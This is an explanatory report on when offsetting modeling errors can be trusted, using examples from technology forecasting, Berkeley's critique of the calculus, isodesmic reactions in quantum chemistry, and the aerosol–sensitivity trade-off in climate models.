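# When offsetting modeling errors can be trusted in technology forecasts

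## What it means to say that a model's errors cancel

Offsetting errors are two or more errors in a model that push its output in opposite directions, so the net error is smaller than the separate ones. They occur when people calculate what they cannot yet measure, such as the energy of a molecule, the temperature in 2100, or the year a new technology will arrive. Technology forecasters, especially those who study artificial intelligence, often use models they know to be wrong in several ways. One defense of such a model is that its errors offset each other.

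Suppose a forecaster predicts that a machine able to do some skilled job will arrive in 2035. The forecast assumes that research budgets will keep growing as fast as they did over the past decade. One critic objects that money will get tighter, so 2035 is too early. Another objects that the forecast leaves out the help that early versions of the machine will give engineers building later ones, so 2035 is too late. The forecaster accepts both points but keeps the date, arguing that the first error makes it perhaps three years early and the second perhaps three years late, so they roughly cancel.

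This is the offsetting-error defence, the argument that people can rely on the model despite its known errors because those errors cancel. It is sometimes right, and scientists design some calculations so that errors cancel. But the forecaster has shown only that the errors have opposite signs, not where the two threes came from or whether they would still match if budgets collapsed.

### The terms

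A model's net error is its output minus the truth, and it reflects the combined effect of all the model's errors. In this report, an error is positive if it makes the output too high, which for a forecast date means too late. Some statisticians use the opposite convention, which works equally well if applied consistently. For example, Sargsyan, Huan and Najm (2019) define a model's discrepancy as truth minus model in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration*.

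Some errors are wrong values for parameters, the numbers that the modeler has to supply, such as the growth rate of research budgets. A structural error is a mistake in the model's equations or an omission, such as leaving out the help from early machines, and no choice of parameter values removes it. Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, give two symptoms of structural error. Either no parameter values let the model reproduce an observation, or the values that fit one observation make the model fit another badly.

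Tuning, also called calibration, means adjusting uncertain parameters until a model's output matches chosen observations. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz explain in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that earth scientists tune models because they usually know the outcome, such as the level of groundwater, much better than the inputs, such as how easily each body of rock lets water through. They therefore work backwards from the outcome to estimate the inputs.

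A regime is a range of parameter values and conditions within which the same influences dominate the outcome. For example, a research field that is short of money is in a different regime from one that has plenty of money but cannot buy enough chips. The calibrated regime is the range of conditions covered by the data used to fit or check the model. It can be a small part of a regime, or end just short of the point where a different influence takes over. *Error Estimates of Theoretical Models* (Dobaczewski, Nazarewicz and Reinhard, 2014), a nuclear physics paper, warns that features of a model that hardly matter in known territory may become dominant in new territory, and that there is no perfect way to estimate such errors in advance.

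### Cancelling at a point and cancelling across a regime

Let x stand for some condition that can change: the year, the size of the research budget, the amount of computing power. Suppose the model has two errors, e₁(x) and e₂(x), whose sizes depend on x, and suppose for now that they simply add. The net error is

E(x) = e₁(x) + e₂(x).

Two errors cancel at a point x₀ if e₁(x₀) + e₂(x₀) = 0, but they cancel across a regime only if e₁(x) + e₂(x) = 0 at every x in it. Their slopes must then also sum to zero throughout the regime, so whenever one error grows, the other must grow just as fast in the opposite direction. If the errors cancel at x₀ but their slopes do not, the net error a short distance h away is roughly h times the sum of the two slopes.

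Take e₁(x) = +0.2x and e₂(x) = −0.1x².

| x | e₁ | e₂ | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | +0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 6 | +1.2 | −3.6 | −2.4 |

The two errors cancel exactly at x = 2. Their slopes there are +0.2 and −0.4, so the cancellation starts to fail as soon as x increases, and by x = 6 the net error is −2.4. If a forecaster's data run only from x = 0 to x = 2, the model looks excellent, because the net error in that range never exceeds 0.1, even though each separate error reaches 0.4. At x = 6 the net error is 24 times the largest in the data, although each error still follows the same simple formula.

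The two errors have opposite signs throughout this example, but that guarantees only that the net error is smaller than the larger of the two. The net error is smaller than both only when the larger error is less than twice the size of the smaller, which here is true only between x = 1 and x = 4.

Averages can also hide the mismatch. The mean of the net error from x = 0 to x = 3 is exactly zero, because the small positive values below x = 2 balance the negative ones above it. Yang and colleagues make the same complaint about tuning climate models to global means, where a region that is too high can balance one that is too low.

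Clockmakers encountered this curve at the end of the eighteenth century. Heat weakens a steel balance spring, so a marine chronometer loses time as it warms. To offset this, makers fitted a compensation balance, a wheel that changes shape with temperature and speeds the chronometer up again. Boettcher's *Middle Temperature Error* explains that a maker could get such a chronometer to keep correct time at only one or two temperatures. If it was correct at one temperature, it lost time at every other. If the maker set it to gain a little at that temperature, it was correct at two temperatures and gained between them, most of all in the middle. The net error in the table has the same shape, with zeros at x = 0 and x = 2 and a peak at x = 1. The compensation was still worth having because it removed most of the temperature error over the range in which ships sailed.

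### When one error changes the size of another

So far the errors have simply added. Often they interact, meaning that correcting one error changes the size of the other.

Suppose a model estimates a field's yearly output of useful results by multiplying the number of researchers by the results each one produces. The true figures are 100 researchers and 10 results each, but the modeler uses 200 and 5, so the estimate of 1,000 results is still correct. Correcting only the headcount would lower the estimate to 500, and correcting only the productivity would raise it to 2,000. The size of the headcount error therefore depends on the productivity figure. It adds 500 results when productivity is set at 5 and 1,000 when productivity is set at its true value of 10.

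The algebra shows where the difference comes from. Write the true values as a and b and the errors in them as δa and δb. The net error is

(a + δa)(b + δb) − ab = b·δa + a·δb + δa·δb.

In this example, the total error is +1,000 − 500 − 500 = 0. The first two terms are the errors measured one at a time, each with everything else correct, and they sum to +500. The third is the product term, which brings the total to zero. A forecaster who estimated each error separately and added them would conclude that the model is 500 results too high, when it is exactly right. In another model, the same procedure could give a total of zero when the model is wrong.

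Dobaczewski and colleagues cite a published checklist for modelers, which says that nobody can analyze the sensitivity of a many-parameter model by changing one parameter at a time. This is because the parameters can interact. Offsetting errors also create a practical problem, with or without interaction. A modeler who fixes one real mistake may make the output worse, and will then be tempted to put the mistake back.

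### Four grounds for expecting cancellation

A forecaster might expect two errors to cancel because they are independent and partly average out, because a shared cause makes them equal and opposite, because the model was tuned, or simply as a matter of judgment. These reasons justify very different amounts of confidence.

Independent errors do offset each other to some extent, because they are unlikely all to point the same way. The amount is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecast date contains four independent errors, each centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 years (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add:

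√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = √16 = 4 years.

Because the four errors are independent, the net error has a standard deviation of 4 years, twice that of any single error. If they were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add up to 8 years. If the independent errors are normally distributed, the chance that the net error is less than one year in either direction is about one in five.

The intuition that errors "average out" probably comes from averaging separate estimates. If four independent estimates of the same date each have a standard deviation of 2 years, their mean has a standard deviation of 1 year, because their sum is divided by four. But when four different errors add up within one estimate, their sum isn't divided.

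The independence of the errors also needs checking. JCGM (2008), the international guide to stating uncertainty in measurement, gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors wired end to end. A laboratory has calibrated all ten against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. The formula for independent errors gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the chain, but the correct figure is 1 ohm because all ten resistors share any error in the standard. Likewise, inputs to a technology forecast that come from the same benchmark or survey share any error in that source.

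The averaging argument applies to errors whose direction nobody knows, but the forecaster in the opening example knows the directions. When a systematic effect is known and significant, JCGM advises correcting for it rather than widening the stated uncertainty to cover it, except in very special circumstances.

Two uncertain errors cancel reliably only if they are linked. If each has a standard deviation of 2 years and their correlation is r, the net standard deviation is √(8 + 8r). With r = 0 that is 2.8 years. With r = −0.5 it is still 2 years, no better than having one of the errors alone. It reaches zero only at r = −1, when the errors are always equal and opposite. That won't happen by chance, but a shared cause can produce it. If we measure the difference between two of the ten resistors instead of wiring them together, the standard's error is in both, so the subtraction removes it.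 Similarly, if a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too heavy, a cook can remove the error by weighing the bowl empty and then full and subtracting.

A shared cause is by far the best of the four grounds, because someone who can name the mechanism can also work out when the errors will stop cancelling. The cook's subtraction gives the right weight as long as the scale is off by the same 50 grams both times. If the scale instead reads 5 percent too heavy, the weight of the flour will still be 5 percent too high after the subtraction.

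Tuning also makes errors cancel, in a way that is easier to misread. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, uses a toy example called the simple machine, which turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. But the real machine loses some work to friction, and more of it at higher effort, so its actual output is y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Leaving out friction is a structural error that makes the model's output too high. Fitting β to unlimited data with x between 0.1 and 4 gives a best value of 0.565, which is below the true efficiency because the fit compensates for the missing friction.

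At x = 3, the missing friction adds 0.254 to the output and the low efficiency subtracts 0.255. The model is therefore within about 0.001 of the true value, even though each error is about 250 times that size. The model overestimates the output at larger x, giving 3.39 instead of 3.0 at x = 6 and 11.3 instead of 6.5 at x = 20.

More data from the same range does not help. In O'Hagan's trials, the fitted efficiency was about three standard deviations from the true value with 11 observations and more than six with 91, because the estimate had become more precise around the wrong number. Sargsyan and colleagues show the same problem in an example relevant to technology forecasting. They fit an exponential growth model to data from a process that levels off. As they add data, the model's calculated uncertainty shrinks around a curve that still does not match.

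What does give the game away is a change of range. O'Hagan's best-fitting efficiency is 0.605 when x runs from 0.1 to 2, and 0.529 when x runs from 2 to 6. A true constant would not move. Golaz, Larson and colleagues (2007), whose abstract appears in *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017), a collection on a method for modeling clouds, turned this into a way of locating faults: tune the model separately to two data sets, and if no single value of a parameter suits both, there must be a related structural error. (A later section takes up such tests for AI forecasts.)

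A modeler can keep the tuned model and add a correction term for whatever it gets wrong, as statisticians do. This works inside the range of the data, but outside that range no data constrain the correction. Even inside the range, the data cannot separate the two errors, because for any efficiency, some correction makes the total fit perfectly. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, who studied the simple machine, recovered the true efficiency only when they included realistic prior knowledge about the correction. For this machine, that means knowing that losses from friction start from zero and grow with effort.

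Modelers often try to guard against canceling errors by tuning on one part of the data and checking on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues write that, in practice, the model almost invariably fails the check at first and modelers then tune it further until it passes, so the check becomes part of the tuning. They also point out that errors in a model's supporting assumptions may cancel without anyone being able to tell. The tuned model deserves trust under conditions like those in its data, but no mechanism keeps its errors canceling under other conditions. The long argument over climate models and the twentieth-century temperature record is largely about this problem.

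That leaves judgment, which JCGM accepts as a basis for stating uncertainty. JCGM notes that judgment can be as reliable as statistics when the statistics come from few observations. But it has to draw on a pool of information, such as earlier measurements, experience with the materials, or a manufacturer's specifications, and the forecaster with the 2035 date has offered none. If the most anyone can defend is that the budget error makes the date 1 to 5 years early and the missing help makes it 1 to 5 years late, then the net error lies anywhere from 4 years early to 4 years late. That is a fair reason to leave 2035 as the middle of the range, but it doesn't support the claim that 2035 is about right.

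### Berkeley's twofold mistake

In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley attacked the calculus with an argument centered on compensating errors. Mathematicians of his day treated tiny increments as real at the start of a calculation and discarded them before the end. Berkeley did not dispute their answers, which were right, but he asked how such reasoning could produce right answers.

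Berkeley's example is the tangent to a parabola, y² = px, where p is a constant. The goal is to find the subtangent, the distance along the axis from the spot directly below the point of tangency to where the tangent line crosses the axis. If the curve were straight over a small step, dx across and dy up, similar triangles would make the subtangent y·dx/dy. But the tangent line rises more than the curve over the same step, by a gap that Berkeley calls z, so dividing by dy instead of dy + z makes the answer too large. The mathematicians then found dy from the rule 2y·dy = p·dx, which leaves out a term, dy². That makes dy too large by dy²/2y, which lowers the answer. Berkeley used a theorem from Apollonius's *Conics* to prove that z and dy²/2y are equal.

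For example, the curve y² = 4x has a true subtangent of 2 at the point x = 1, y = 2. If dx is 3, the curve climbs to y = 4, so the true dy is 2. Treating the curve as straight then gives a subtangent of 2 × 3/2 = 3, which is too large. But the faulty rule puts dy at 3, which gives 2 × 3/3 = 2, exactly the right answer, even though the step is three times as long as x. Berkeley noticed this and remarked that the increments might as well be a foot or a yard long.

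This cancellation fully meets the standard set by the algebra above. It holds along the whole parabola and for a step of any size, because both errors equal the gap between curve and tangent, and one is added and the other subtracted. Berkeley still objected that the mathematicians had reached the right answer without knowing how. Error, he wrote, "may bring forth Truth, though it cannot bring forth Science". He thought they were inferring sound principles from true conclusions, even though a true conclusion can follow from false premises. Oreskes and colleagues make the same objection to calling a model verified because its output matches the data.

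Historians still argue over details. *One of Berkeley's arguments on compensating errors in the calculus* (2011) argues that Berkeley was unclear about whether the increments he criticized were infinitely small or finite. It also argues that a later theory of compensating errors, by the French mathematician Lazare Carnot, was essentially different from Berkeley's and did not continue it. Mathematicians eventually rebuilt the calculus on limits and kept the results.

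Berkeley's logical point was that a correct result is only weak evidence for the reasoning that led to it. He told mathematicians that if they insisted on defending their method by its answers, they would have to rely on induction and give up demonstration. Most forecasters have no proof of their methods and already rely on induction. If a model has matched the past five years, that justifies some trust in its forecast for a sixth year that resembles them. To justify the same trust under different conditions, its author needs to explain why the two errors are the same size, as Berkeley did for the parabola.

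## Quantum chemistry: calculations designed so that errors cancel

Chemists who calculate the energies of molecules have had such an explanation for more than fifty years. They use it to choose what to calculate, so that errors they cannot remove cancel in the answer.

Chemists need errors to cancel because the error they can tolerate is tiny compared with the energies involved. Karton, Gruzman and Martin (2009), in *Benchmark thermochemistry of the CnH2n+2 alkane isomers (n=2–8)*, put the energy needed to break butane, a chain of four carbon atoms with hydrogens attached, into separate atoms at 1,220 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists generally aim to be within 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. For butane, that is an error of less than 0.1 percent. Exact calculation is rarely feasible because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of electrons,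 as Liang and Head-Gordon (2025) note in *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)*.

Usually, though, chemists want a difference in energy. The energy a reaction absorbs or releases is the energy of the products minus that of the reactants, so any error common to both sides cancels, just as the kitchen scale's extra 50 grams did. The problem is to find a reaction whose two sides have the same error.

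### Counting bonds

Much of the error in an approximate method comes from its treatment of electrons that are close together, especially those that form a bond. Bonding electrons stay mostly near the two atoms they join, so a carbon–hydrogen bond in propane is very similar to one in ethane. A method that makes one too strong will therefore make the other too strong by nearly the same amount.

In 1970, Hehre, Ditchfield, Radom and Pople turned this into a rule for choosing reactions. In an isodesmic reaction (from the Greek for "equal bond"), both sides have the same number of bonds of each type. The reaction only has to balance on paper, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can carry it out in a laboratory.

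Suppose a method is used to model the reaction propane + methane → 2 ethane, and its error is 2 units for every carbon–carbon bond and 0.5 units for every carbon–hydrogen bond.

| | Carbon–carbon bonds | Carbon–hydrogen bonds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propane | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Methane | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Left side in total | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Right side (two ethanes) | 2 | 12 | 10 |

The 10-unit errors cancel in the subtraction. If the chemist instead calculated the energy needed to break propane into atoms, the answer would be wrong by 8 units, because separate atoms have no bonds and so no error to offset propane's.

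The cancellation doesn't depend on the values 2 and 0.5. With errors of 7 and −3 per bond, each side would be wrong by −22 and the difference would still be zero. The chemist only needs to know that the error is the same for every bond of a given type.

To find an unknown energy, such as propane's, a chemist calculates the energy of the reaction with a method that needs little computation, looks up accurate values for methane and ethane, and solves for propane. In *Applications of isodesmic-type reactions for computational thermochemistry*, Chan, Collins and Raghavachari (2021) work through a harder case with a very crude method, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of all the others. They calculate the heat of formation of 1,2-butadiene (the heat absorbed when the compound forms from its elements) from three reactions, each with more in common between its two sides than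 the one before. The measured value is 38.8 kcal/mol. Figures here are converted from kilojoules.

| What the two sides have in common | 1,2-butadiene reacts with | Products | Calculated value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of electron pairs | 5 hydrogen | 4 methane | 103.9 | +65.1 |
| Also the number of each type of bond | 2 methane | ethane + 2 ethene | 36.7 | −2.0 |
| Also the immediate surroundings of each atom | ethene | propene + allene | 38.5 | −0.2 |

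The method is equally crude in all three rows. Matching the bonds removes about 97 percent of the error, and matching the atoms' surroundings removes most of the rest.

### Matching the surroundings of a bond

Some error remains because the bonds keep their number and type "but with a change in their relation to one another", according to the 1970 definition quoted in *Isodesmic Reactions*, a University of Munich teaching page. Propane's middle carbon is attached to two other carbons, but no carbon in methane or ethane is, so any error that depends on that arrangement has nothing on the other side of the reaction to cancel it.

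Chemists have responded by matching more features of the molecules on the two sides of a reaction. In a *homodesmotic reaction*, as the international chemistry union (IUPAC) defines it, both sides have equal numbers of carbon atoms in each bonding state (roughly, whether they form single, double or triple bonds). The carbon–hydrogen bonds also match according to how many hydrogens each carbon holds. Wheeler and colleagues (2009) arranged these reaction types into a graded series, and in the highest grade the groups next to every bond match too. Chan and colleagues report that, for a range of hydrocarbons, reactions of this grade give heats of formation to within about 1 kilojoule per mole (a quarter of a kcal/mol), even with fairly modest methods.

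Karton and colleagues studied the reaction butane + ethane → 2 propane, in which both sides have the same number of carbons with one carbon neighbor and the same number with two. The hardest part of a molecule's energy to calculate is electron correlation, the effect of electrons avoiding one another. It accounts for more than 250 kcal/mol of butane's atomization energy, the energy needed to break the molecule into atoms. None of the four correlation terms they list for the reaction exceeds 0.03 kcal/mol. If a method got every molecule's correlation energy wrong by the same 1 percent, butane's atomization energy would be off by at least 2.5 kcal/mol and the reaction's energy by less than 0.001.

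Choosing what to match still takes chemical judgment. *Accurate Thermochemistry of Hydrocarbon Radicals*, which extends Wheeler's scheme to molecules with unpaired electrons, argues that the existing definition of the highest grade is flawed. Molecules with several aromatic rings cause a different problem, because some of their electrons spread around a whole ring rather than belonging to one bond. *Enthalpy of Formation of Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbons and Heterocyclic Aromatic Compounds* (2025) reports that ordinary isodesmic reactions give large errors for these molecules. The remedy it describes, which Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2005, is to conserve the rings as well as the bonds.

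### Long chains and the B3LYP method

The best-known failure involves much simpler molecules, the alkanes, which contain only carbon, hydrogen and single bonds. The method that fails on them is B3LYP, one of the most popular in chemistry. It is a version of density functional theory, which calculates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, so B3LYP blends several approximate formulas. Its developers fitted the proportions to data, which makes B3LYP a tuned model.

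Redfern and Zapol (2000) found that B3LYP's heat of formation for hexadecane, a chain of 16 carbons, was wrong by more than 30 kcal/mol. Spread over the molecule's 49 bonds, that is only about 0.6 kcal/mol per bond. According to Karton and colleagues, density functional errors in the energy of breaking an unbranched alkane into atoms generally grow in direct proportion to the length of the chain.

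An isodesmic reaction doesn't remove all of that error, so not all of it comes from the bonds. In *Overcoming systematic DFT errors for hydrocarbon reaction energies* (2010), Steinmann, Wodrich and Corminboeuf tested B3LYP on four sets of hydrocarbon reactions, three of which contained only isodesmic reactions. The average error over the four sets was 14.1 kcal/mol. They also report that most density functional methods underestimate the energy of the propane reaction in the table above, and of the corresponding reactions for longer alkanes.

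What the bond count leaves unmatched is an attraction between carbon groups that are not bonded to each other but share a neighbor, like the two ends of propane. Steinmann and colleagues give its value in propane as 2.83 kcal/mol. Methane and ethane have no such pairs. An unbranched chain of n carbons has n − 2 of them, and its isodesmic reaction is

CₙH₂ₙ₊₂ + (n − 2) CH₄ → (n − 1) C₂H₆.

For a chain of n carbons, both sides of the reaction have n − 1 carbon–carbon bonds and 6(n − 1) carbon–hydrogen bonds, so the bonds match at every length. But the left side has n − 2 attracting pairs and the right side has none. If a method misses u of the attraction in each pair, the error in the reaction energy is (n − 2)u. If u is 1 kcal/mol, the error is 1 kcal/mol for propane, 8 for a ten-carbon chain and 14 for hexadecane. A chemist who checked the method only on propane would see only the 1 kcal/mol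 error and could reasonably be satisfied with the method.

The numbers of bonds and pairs both grow steadily with chain length, so a growing error does not by itself show which one causes it. The isodesmic reaction helps separate the two because it cancels the errors from the bonds and leaves the rest.

Branching makes the problem worse. Steinmann and colleagues cite work by Check and Gilbert on the energy needed to break a single carbon–carbon bond. The error grew as methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) replaced the hydrogens around the bond, even though the bond's formal type stayed the same. It reached more than 20 kcal/mol for the central bond of tetramethylbutane.

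Chemists do not fully agree on the source of the attraction. Much of it seems to be dispersion, a weak force between nearby groups of electrons that standard density functionals handle badly. Steinmann and colleagues reduced the average error to 0.8 kcal/mol by adding a dispersion correction to another standard functional, PBE. This is good evidence for dispersion, but they had fitted the correction to experimental energy differences, so the fitting may account for some of the improvement. They also found that standard functionals make groups repel each other too strongly at short range, and that correcting the long-range exchange term helped even without a dispersion correction.

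### Matched reactions with larger errors

Liang and Head-Gordon's benchmark of 29 functionals shows how much the benefit of matching depends on the method. They added dispersion corrections to functionals that lacked them and reported each error as a multiple of a baseline. Multiplying by the baseline gives these average errors for alkanes, in kcal/mol:

| Functional, with dispersion correction | Breaking alkanes into atoms | Isodesmic reactions of alkanes |
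|---|---|---|
| revPBE | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| B3LYP | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Matching the bonds reduces revPBE's error by more than 90 percent, but B3LYP does slightly worse on the matched reactions. B3LYP's errors may already have been offsetting each other. Its developers tuned it partly on atomization energies, which could have made errors in the bonds offset errors elsewhere in the molecule. An isodesmic reaction would remove the bond errors and leave the others with nothing to offset them, just as fixing one mistake in a tuned model can make its output worse. Liang and Head-Gordon do not test this explanation, and the two columns cover slightly different sets of molecules. They no longer recommend B3LYP except for calculating molecular shapes and vibrations.

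Another possible cause is that balancing the reaction for a large hydrocarbon takes many small molecules, and any error in a small molecule counts once for each copy. Lara, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *An algorithm for atom-centered lossy compression of the atomic orbital basis*, found this effect while testing a way to speed up calculations. Their method discards the least important of the mathematical functions that describe the electrons. The resulting error depends on how many near and distant neighbors each atom has, and it is zero for methane.

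In one of their reactions, a large hydrocarbon combines with 22 methanes to give 18 ethanes. Both sides have the same number of each type of bond, but this approximation's errors do not come from individual bonds, so matching the bonds does not cancel them. For every unit of error in the large hydrocarbon, the 18 ethanes together have 5 units and the methanes have none, so the reaction energy is wrong by 4 units. When the same group compared different shapes of one 20-carbon chain, where each atom keeps the same bonded neighbors, the error in the energy differences was about a tenth of the error in the energies of the individual shapes.

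Lara and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that errors will cancel when choosing how many functions to discard. *Mitigating error cancellation in density functional approximations via machine learning correction* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without cancellation. An earlier machine-learned correction to B3LYP, trained mainly on energy differences, had improved atomization energies but left the energies of reaction barriers about as inaccurate as before. An and colleagues attribute this to the reliance on cancellation and a narrow set of training data. They trained a new correction only on the total energies of 18 atoms and 11 small molecules, but it improved energy differences too.

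### What the chemists know about their errors

All this work depends on accurate reference data from measurements or better calculations. Chan and colleagues describe tests on 261 bonds, in which B3LYP's average error for the energy needed to break a bond was 6.4 kcal/mol. Calculating each bond relative to one of two well-known reference bonds reduced the error to 1.8 kcal/mol. Using 45 reference bonds reduced it only to 1.5, so most of the benefit came from two accurate values. Without reference data, chemists could not have used the cancellation or noticed where it failed.

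Chemists also know why the errors should match, so they can predict when they won't. By counting the attracting pairs in hexadecane, they can tell before running the calculation that matching its bonds will not be enough to make the errors cancel. The forecaster who kept the 2035 date has no similar way to check whether the forecast's errors should cancel.

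## Climate models: aerosols, clouds and the twentieth-century record

Climate modelers cannot look up how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, as a chemist can look up the heat of formation of ethane. They have only one record of the planet's warming. Throughout that record, humans had two large effects on temperature, warming the planet with greenhouse gases and cooling it with air pollution. A model that exaggerates both effects can match the record as well as one that gets both right.

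### Forcing, sensitivity and aerosols

Radiative forcing is a change in Earth's energy balance caused by something outside the climate system, such as extra carbon dioxide from power stations, and is measured in watts per square meter (W/m²). If the forcing is positive, Earth absorbs more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the two balance again. Climate sensitivity is how much Earth eventually warms when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

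Models differ widely in their sensitivity. Modeling centers run the same experiments every few years in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and in its sixth round, CMIP6, sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Most of the difference comes from clouds. Warming changes clouds, which may then let in more sunlight or less. This effect is called the cloud feedback, and it is positive if it adds to the warming.

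Aerosols are tiny particles in the air. The most important ones here are sulfates, which form from the sulfur dioxide released by burning coal and oil. They reflect sunlight, and they also change clouds, because water condenses on them. A polluted cloud has more and smaller droplets, which make it brighter and may make it last longer. This effect on clouds, called aerosol–cloud interaction, is usually larger than the direct reflection of sunlight and much harder to estimate.

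Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues (2012), in *Reply to "Comments on 'Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?'"*, compare the observed warming at the time, about 0.8 °C, with the 2.1 °C that the long-lived greenhouse gases already in the air should eventually cause if climate sensitivity is 3 °C. They argue that the oceans' slowness to warm explains little of the gap, which leaves aerosol cooling, a lower sensitivity, or both.

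### Two models with the same past

A simple equation, which Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) give in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, shows why the record cannot easily tell these apart. While forcing is gradually increasing,

warming ≈ F / (κ + α),

where F is the total forcing, κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up for each degree of warming, and α is the extra energy that the planet loses to space for each degree. (Their version has a minus sign because they count α as negative.) A model with a high sensitivity has a small α. Across climate models κ runs from about 0.5 to 1.2 and α from 0.6 to 1.8, and the two add up to about 2 on average. Dividing the 2003 forcing of 1.7 W/m² by 2 gives 0.85 °C, close to the warming that had occurred.

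In a hypothetical model A, κ + α is 1.5, so each W/m² produces 0.67 °C of warming. In a hypothetical model B, κ + α is 2.5, so each W/m² produces 0.40 °C.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past greenhouse forcing (W/m²) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Past aerosol forcing | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Warming per W/m² (°C) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| **Past warming (°C)** | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| Future greenhouse forcing (W/m²) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
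| Future aerosol forcing | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| **Future warming (°C)** | **3.1** | **1.9** |

Both models match the past exactly, but their forecasts differ by 1.2 °C after people clean up the air and aerosol cooling falls by three-quarters in each.

Suppose the truth lies between the two models, with past aerosol forcing of −1.2 W/m² and 0.5 °C of warming per W/m², which also gives 0.8 °C of past warming. Model A then has two offsetting errors. Its aerosols cool too much, which alone would make past warming 0.2 °C too low, and its climate responds too strongly, which alone would make it 0.27 °C too high. The remaining 0.07 °C cancels when the errors are combined, because the stronger response acts on a smaller net forcing. After the cleanup, true aerosol forcing would be −0.3 W/m² and true warming 2.35 °C, so model A would be about 0.7 °C too high and model B about 0.4 °C too low.

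The errors keep cancelling over time as long as the ratio of aerosol to greenhouse forcing stays the same. If both forcings had doubled, the models would still have agreed, each giving 1.6 °C. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, makes the same point about real projections, which for the next few decades depend little on the strength of aerosol forcing as long as that ratio stays similar. But there is good reason to expect the ratio to fall. Schwartz and colleagues point out that these aerosols stay in the air for about a week, while the long-lived greenhouse gases stay for decades to centuries. If people stop burning coal, the cooling ends almost at once and most of the warming influence remains.

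### What matching the record shows

This trade-off appears in real climate models. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared a wide range of models and found that their total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two. Models with higher climate sensitivity tended to have lower total forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold across the models.

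Knutti found the same pattern in the next set of models, CMIP3, but the correlation between sensitivity and total forcing was only about −0.5, which leaves many exceptions. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, examined a Japanese model with high sensitivity that warmed least over the century and an American model with low to middling sensitivity that warmed most. Schmidt (2016), in *Tuning in to climate models*, notes that twentieth-century warming in the CMIP5 simulations ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, which is far too wide for them all to have been tuned precisely to the record. The errors in many models therefore offset each other only in part.

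Knutti also found that only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only 5 included the longer life of polluted clouds. The models matched the record anyway. To test what would happen if modelers added the missing effects, Knutti ran a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol strengths. Another −0.5 W/m² of aerosol forcing spoiled the match, and another −1.0 W/m² cut the simulated warming to about half the observed amount. To restore the match after adding only −0.5 W/m², the average sensitivity had to rise by at least 2 °C, to 5.2 °C.

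So either the missing effects were small or the match was partly spurious. Knutti thought it more likely that they were small. Schwartz and colleagues reject this kind of inference as circular. They argue that a modeler can reproduce the record with strong aerosol cooling and high climate sensitivity or with weak cooling and low sensitivity, so one cannot infer from a match how strong the cooling is. They are right if the record is the only evidence. Knutti's reading also needs a separate reason to think that sensitivity is not above 5 °C.

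There is less disagreement about how well matching the observed warming tests a model. Model developers know how much the planet has warmed, and Knutti accepts that this knowledge influences their choices, consciously or not. The temperature record should therefore count as a constraint on the models, like the observed extent of sea ice, rather than as an independent check on the finished models. A model that matches the record offers one consistent explanation of the past, and other models may offer different ones.

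None of this undermines the evidence that people caused most of the recent warming, because that evidence comes from patterns of warming across the planet and over time, not from the global average. Researchers compare these patterns and allow the strength of each influence to vary. According to Knutti, natural influences don't produce the observed patterns even when researchers inflate the response to them.

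Crook and Forster found that future warming depends much more on a model's feedbacks than past warming did, so forecasts are more sensitive to errors in those feedbacks. They concluded that giving more weight to the CMIP3 models that best reproduce the twentieth-century record cannot narrow the range of forecasts.

### Looking at the hemispheres separately

By CMIP6, many more models included the effect of aerosols on clouds, and several had much higher climate sensitivities than before. In *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021), Wang, Soden and colleagues asked how such different models could all roughly reproduce the past climate.

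They used 30 models and had to separate two effects on the same clouds. To measure the cloud feedback, they used an experiment in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples and aerosols do not change. To measure the aerosol effect, they took the total change in the clouds' effect on the energy balance in each model's simulation of the past and subtracted the part that warming alone would have caused. They estimated that part from another experiment in which only carbon dioxide changes.

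The models with a more positive cloud feedback tended to have stronger aerosol cooling (r² = 0.60). The researchers then compared the nine models with the most positive cloud feedback to the nine with the least positive. In the first group, clouds had a net cooling effect over the late twentieth century, even though clouds add most to greenhouse warming in these models. The two groups' average global temperatures differed significantly in only a few scattered years.

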